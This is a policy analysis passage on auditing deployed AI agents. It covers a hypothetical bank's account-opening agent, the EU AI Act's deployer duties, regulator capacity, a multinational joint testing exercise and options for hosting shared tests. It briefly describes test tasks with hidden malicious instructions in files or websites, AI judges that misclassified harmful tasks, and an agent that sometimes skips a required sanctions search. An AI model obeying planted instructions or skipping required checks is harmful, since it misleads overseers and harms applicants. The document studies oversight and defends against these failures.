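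The auditor's report should also say where its evidence came from. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private material behind its conclusions, including a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public can't read and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. These marks help readers tell which conclusions depend on trusting METR and Anthropic, even though they can't see the evidence themselves.

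Records can be genuine and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that monitored public web pages. Of 298 pages that changed, 294 kept the same length, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly every change. The provider also had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. A fingerprint of part of a page is valid, but it is not evidence of what the rest contained. Every important record should therefore include whether the observation finished, which runs it was meant to cover and which it left out.

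In the example, the agent complied in 99.9% of the 11,760 approvals with a full trace. If it skipped the search in all of the other 240, the figure for all 12,000 would be 97.9%. The bank might be tempted to announce only the higher figure, but the auditor should give both and say when the 240 approvals took place. If they are scattered across three months, the missing traces may be due to ordinary storage faults. If they all come from the two days after a model update, the auditor has no evidence about the days when the agent was most likely to have changed.

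## Legal duties and proposals for shared infrastructure

If the bank operates in the European Union, AI law currently requires very few of these tests, logs and audits. The EU AI Act will require more from December 2027, but most other recent laws and agreements apply to developers and their models rather than to the agent the bank has deployed.

### What the EU AI Act will require of the bank

The Act's duties for running systems apply mainly to high-risk uses, which include credit assessment (National Law Review). The Act lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Checking passports for forgeries therefore probably wouldn't make the bank's agent high-risk, but flagging applicants with credit scores below 600 might, particularly if the account comes with an overdraft. Lawyers could easily disagree about this. Gardhouse and colleagues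 cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

If the agent is high-risk, Article 72 requires its developer to run a "post-market monitoring" system that collects and analyses data on the agent's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, the developer must also examine how the agent interacts with other AI systems, such as the credit bureau's. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring continuous auditing, but the developer will learn about the waived proof of address only if the bank sends it the data. The European Commission must also publish guidance on this monitoring, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

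A summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's own duties as a deployer. The bank must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the agent, monitor it, and tell applicants when the agent helps make decisions about them. It must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short to trace a failure back to an old stored note.

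Under *Article 26*, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank's financial supervisor will therefore largely decide how closely the bank has to watch its agent. This could work well, since supervisors already inspect banks' controls, but general governance rules don't require the bank to count flags by group or retest after a model update.

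Gardhouse and colleagues find another gap in the rules on human oversight. A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it, and may specify measures for the deployer to carry out. But the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry them out. The developer could tell the bank to have an officer review every refusal, and the bank could arguably meet its duty by appointing a trained officer who reviews very few.

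An auditor should therefore ask for more than the officer's job title. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* likewise says that an organisational chart is not enough. It asks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, what triggers their intervention, whom they tell, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. At the bank, the record might show that on 3 March the officer on duty confirmed that five passports were forged and, at 14:10, removed the agent's account-opening tool.

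These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the bank's agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment also clarified the grace period for systems in use before the new date. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the agent's model in 2028 might count as a significant change. A growing memory probably wouldn't, even though it can change the agent's behaviour just as much.

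### Laws and agreements that mostly cover developers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025, and the code of practice explains how developers can meet them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. A developer that signs it describes in a framework how it handles the most serious risks. By the time it releases a model, it also has to give the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards for that model. (It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith.)

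The code mentions safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but lets each developer decide which are suitable. The report covers a particular model, so it can't include the bank's stored notes or the credit bureau's data format.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act assign their main duties based on who the developer is. Gardhouse and colleagues think this avoids some of the difficulty of classifying each system, but note that both laws focus on large developers. If a small company builds the bank's agent on a large developer's model, the laws apply to the large developer but probably not to the small company, which chose the agent's tools and wrote its instructions.

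Some voluntary instruments apply more directly to deployed agents. Singapore's framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and its advice on human approval fits the bank's agent well. The Australian addendum also covers agents in use, but only those of government agencies. By contrast, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 concerns the companies. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor appointed under the accord could approve a developer's controls without seeing any traces from a bank.

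| Instrument | Who should act | Date | Effect on the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | The developer must monitor the running agent if it is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | The bank must monitor it, largely through financial rules |
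| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers, with a voluntary code | 2 August 2025 | Covers the model, but not the bank's tools or memory |
| California's transparency act | Mainly large developers | 1 January 2026 | No direct duty for the bank |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | 1 January 2027 | No direct duty for the bank |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Released 22 January 2026 | Useful advice without legal force |
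| Australian addendum | Government agencies | No date for private companies | The bank can copy it |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Signed 29 September 2026 | None, except through the developer's own controls |

### Can regulators keep watching?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave, because reports made before release go out of date. The Act requires updates, but developers can generally provide them as periodic reports, which may miss what happens between one report and the next. Out-of-date information also weakens other rules. For example, under the code, developers' tests should match the "state of the art", but a regulator that doesn't know what current agents can do can't judge whether the tests meet that standard.

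European authorities can already demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning and, under some conditions, read source code. The difficulty is knowing when and where to use these powers.

A regulator can't solve this by collecting every trace. Suppose 500 banks each run an agent 10,000 times a day, and each bank's monitor raises 104 alarms, as in the earlier example. The regulator would receive 52,000 alarms a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the work would require more than 1,000 people working full days.

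A small monthly report would be more useful. Each bank could send about 20 figures, including its test results, changes to the model or tools, unjustified waivers and flags by group, each with the number of runs behind it. Software could compare the banks and identify unusual ones, which the regulator could then ask for traces. If 40 banks that use the same model all began to miss more forgeries in the same week, the regulator would notice a problem that each bank might have attributed to chance. This report is my own illustration of continuing visibility, since Gardhouse and colleagues don't specify what regulators should receive or how often. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing as open questions.

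Even modest reports need people who can interpret them. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which do unrelated work such as promoting robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, which employs about 30 people and focuses on the risks of the most capable models acting as agents. They also report that senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000, and AI companies' European offices often pay more.

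The AI Office can't match the companies, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it doesn't match the British government either. They also say the Office has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power that serious tests require. The UK institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

Splitting supervision among several authorities makes the shortage worse. Suppose one company builds the bank's agent on another company's model. The AI Office supervises the model, a national authority supervises the agent's developer, and the financial supervisor oversees the bank. If a failure appears only when a new model is used with new instructions, as in the bank's earlier test, the AI Office might find little wrong with the model, and the national authority might consider the instructions sensible.

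The 2026 amendment generally gives enforcement to the AI Office when the same company builds both the model and the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this larger role among the main changes. This arrangement removes one boundary between authorities but adds work for an already understaffed office. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information collected under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. This would help authorities compare cases, but the pool wouldn't cover suppliers such as the credit bureau, which have to provide very little information under the Act.

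### What public institutes learned from testing agents together

Public institutes have some experience of sharing this work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran with the European Commission in 2025. It was their network's third exercise, after rounds in November 2024 and February 2025, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The participants mainly wanted to improve their testing methods, and they didn't name the models they tested.

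Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and the simulated tools the agents needed from English into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a file of messages that included a password. Two models served as agents, two others judged the results, and people then made their own judgements.

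One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These scores reflect ability as well as safety, because an agent could fail an innocent task by being unable to use a tool. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed in execution. Each agent tried each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

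The AI judges were a bigger problem. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of cases and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. One task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless.

Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A bank whose customers write in Kiswahili would therefore need more human reviewers than one whose customers write in English, and it may have less money to pay them. Results in one language can also mislead people about another. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't use the tools. The team expects these agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Countries without a testing institute would have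 to rely on others to notice the change.

The UK led a second set of tests, on cybersecurity. Three institutes first ran the same two models with the same settings on 119 tasks, ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly improved its success rate, and removing one tool had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Repeating tasks reduced uncertainty up to about five attempts, and further attempts added little.

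They also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task were to read "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and 4 of the 10 attempts failed because of it. They searched the failed attempts for signs of technical trouble and found them in 40% of one model's and 13% of the other's. The agents could often have worked around the trouble, so these figures don't show how many failures it caused. Even so, a comparison of the two models' scores would partly measure how well they coped with a broken test.

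The exercise shows that public bodies can agree on tasks, share the work and find mistakes that a single tester might miss. But they tested models in simple agent setups with simulated tools. They didn't test any agent in use at a company, or how agents from different organisations interact. A joint test of the bank's and the bureau's agents would need cooperation from both companies, which no institute had to obtain for this exercise.

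Developers and public institutes can also share testing software. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another by simulating its users and tools. Another model then scores the transcripts. The UK institute used an early version to help test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shared tool makes it much easier for others to repeat a test, but two institutes that use it with the same scoring model may make the same mistakes.

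The United States has concentrated on standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation started in February 2026. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The centre asked for public comments on agent security, and another part of NIST asked for comments on how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. This work could eventually help the bank and the bureau connect their traces. So far, the initiative promotes voluntary standards and doesn't require anyone to audit an agent.

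### Who should run the shared parts?

The bank and its suppliers could share definitions of failures, hidden test cases, a place to test their agents together, and a record of which versions passed. Building these separately would be wasteful. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that voluntary groups can't close, but don't recommend a particular policy.

There are at least five possible hosts.

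| Host | Who sees raw traces | Who pays | Who can compel participation | Who answers for errors | How comparable are results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Its inspectors, when they have a reason | Taxpayers or a levy | The regulator, within its legal powers | The regulator, before courts and parliament | Good within one country |
| A network of public institutes | Each institute, for the tests it runs | Governments | No one, unless national law adds a duty | Each institute, but joint mistakes may have no clear owner | Good across countries if they share tasks and judging rules |
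| An audit standards board | Auditors, and the board when it inspects their work | Audited companies, through a compulsory fee | The board, if a law gives it that power | The auditor for the audit and the board for the standard | Good if the board checks how auditors apply the standard |
| An industry consortium | Preferably an independent operator | Members | Members can exclude a company but can't force an outsider to join | Whoever the membership agreement names | Good among members |
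| The parties to a contract | The two companies, within agreed limits | The two companies | Either one, as long as the other wants its business | Whoever the contract makes liable | Poor between different pairs |

Contracts are the quickest option because they don't depend on a new law, but small lenders may lack the bargaining power to impose terms. If each contract sets its own test, a bureau with 200 customers might have to take 200 slightly different tests.

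An industry consortium could replace separate sets of tests with one shared set. If the tests cost $500,000 a year to maintain, and 50 banks each ran their agents 3.65 million times a year, a fee of about 0.27 cents per run would cover the cost. Each bank would pay roughly $10,000 a year, but it could avoid even this small fee by staying out of the consortium and copying the published tests. If a member hides a failure, the harshest penalty a consortium can usually impose is expulsion.

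A regulator can require everyone to take part. It could also assign auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. But if it writes the tests, runs them and decides on penalties, it may be reluctant to admit that one of its tests was faulty. It also can't compel a company that operates only abroad, although it can tell the banks it regulates not to use that company's agent.

Public institutes have no products to sell, and the joint exercise suggests that they are good at finding faults in tests. They are less suited to deciding whether one bank's agent is safe to use. A network also has to decide who corrects mistakes in its joint work. In the analysis in Seah and colleagues' report, raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced the performance of Model E but not Model F. The report's list of key findings has this the other way round, with Model F getting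 worse and Model E largely unaffected. Readers can check the analysis in this case, but a bank that relied on the list might have chosen poor settings.

An audit standards board would do a narrower job. It would define what an audit has to cover, license auditors and inspect samples of their work, while the auditors examined the agents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after several accounting scandals, works this way for audits of listed companies. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through compulsory fees, so auditors can't cut the board's income by complaining. Financial auditors had decades of practice before that board existed, so a board for AI might have to begin with simple checks, such as whether an agent searched a sanctions list.

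Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed shared infrastructure for auditing AI. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and developers of certified products would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would encourage developers to seek certification without requiring it. It could also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to inspect the certifiers.

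No matter who hosts the tests, common tasks don't guarantee comparable results. Suppose an agent handles 10% of test applications wrongly. One host's judge detects 80% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the good runs, so it reports a failure rate of

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

Another host's judge detects 60% and wrongly fails 2%, and reports

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 7.8%

The same agent looks considerably safer at the second host. The hosts can detect this by exchanging a few hundred traces that people have carefully labelled and publishing how their judges performed on them.

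It is probably best to divide the work. Public institutes could maintain a core set of tests, and a standards board could license the auditors who use them. The regulator could require participation for agents that make serious decisions, and a charge per run could pay for the whole system. The traces would stay with the bank until an auditor or the regulator had a reason to ask for them. The bank can start before any of this exists, because its contract with the bureau can already use shared definitions and name whoever will host later tests.

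### Competition, capture and a single point of failure

Competition lawyers may object that rivals shouldn't exchange this much information. Sharing prices is a real danger, because the bureaus' agents could use them to avoid undercutting each other. Even averages can reveal too much. If only two bureaus take part and the published average error rate is 5%, a bureau with a rate of 3% can work out that its rival's is 7%.

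The host can avoid most of this by keeping current prices and credit limits out of the shared results and publishing averages only for groups of at least five companies. In a group of five, one company can't work out another's figure unless the other three share theirs. Joint tests of pricing agents need real pricing behaviour, so an independent operator should run them and keep the prices to itself.

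Competition law can also cause problems if the members agree to stop buying from any company that fails the test, since large firms could use the agreement to shut out a small rival. It is safer to publish the criteria, let companies appeal, and have each bank decide for itself whether to buy.

Large firms might also gain too much influence over the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report that industry supplies most members of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but many lack the money or don't know that they can. More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the code of practice under independent chairs, but critics still complained that several large American developers had privileged access to the drafters.

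Firms need to be involved because outsiders may write a test that no real agent could take. The host can involve them without giving them control by limiting industry's share of votes, paying smaller deployers and consumer groups for their time, and publishing objections alongside the final rule. People affected by an agent's mistakes should also help decide what error rates are tolerable. Otherwise, large developers might set a false-flag limit that suits their products, and an immigrant refused a bank account because of a false flag would have had no say in that limit.

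Finally, a central host could become a single point of failure. Suppose 50 banks each write their own test, and each test has a 30% chance of missing a certain kind of forgery. On average, 15 banks miss it. If the banks instead share a better test with a 10% chance of missing it, the average falls to 5, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 banks miss it.

If every bank uses the shared test and its own, the chance that both miss is

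0.10 × 0.30 = 3%

as long as the mistakes are independent. On average 1.5 banks miss the forgery, and it is very unlikely that all of them do. The shared test should therefore be a minimum, and the regulator shouldn't let banks drop their own tests once they pass it.

The same reasoning applies to security. An outage at the host could stop every bank from approving an update, and a break-in could expose all their traces. If a second institute keeps a working copy of the tests, the banks can still approve updates during an outage. If the traces stay at the banks, a break-in at the host exposes the test cases but not the applicants' passports. The host would then have to replace the stolen test cases, and until it did, the banks would have to rely more on their own test cases.
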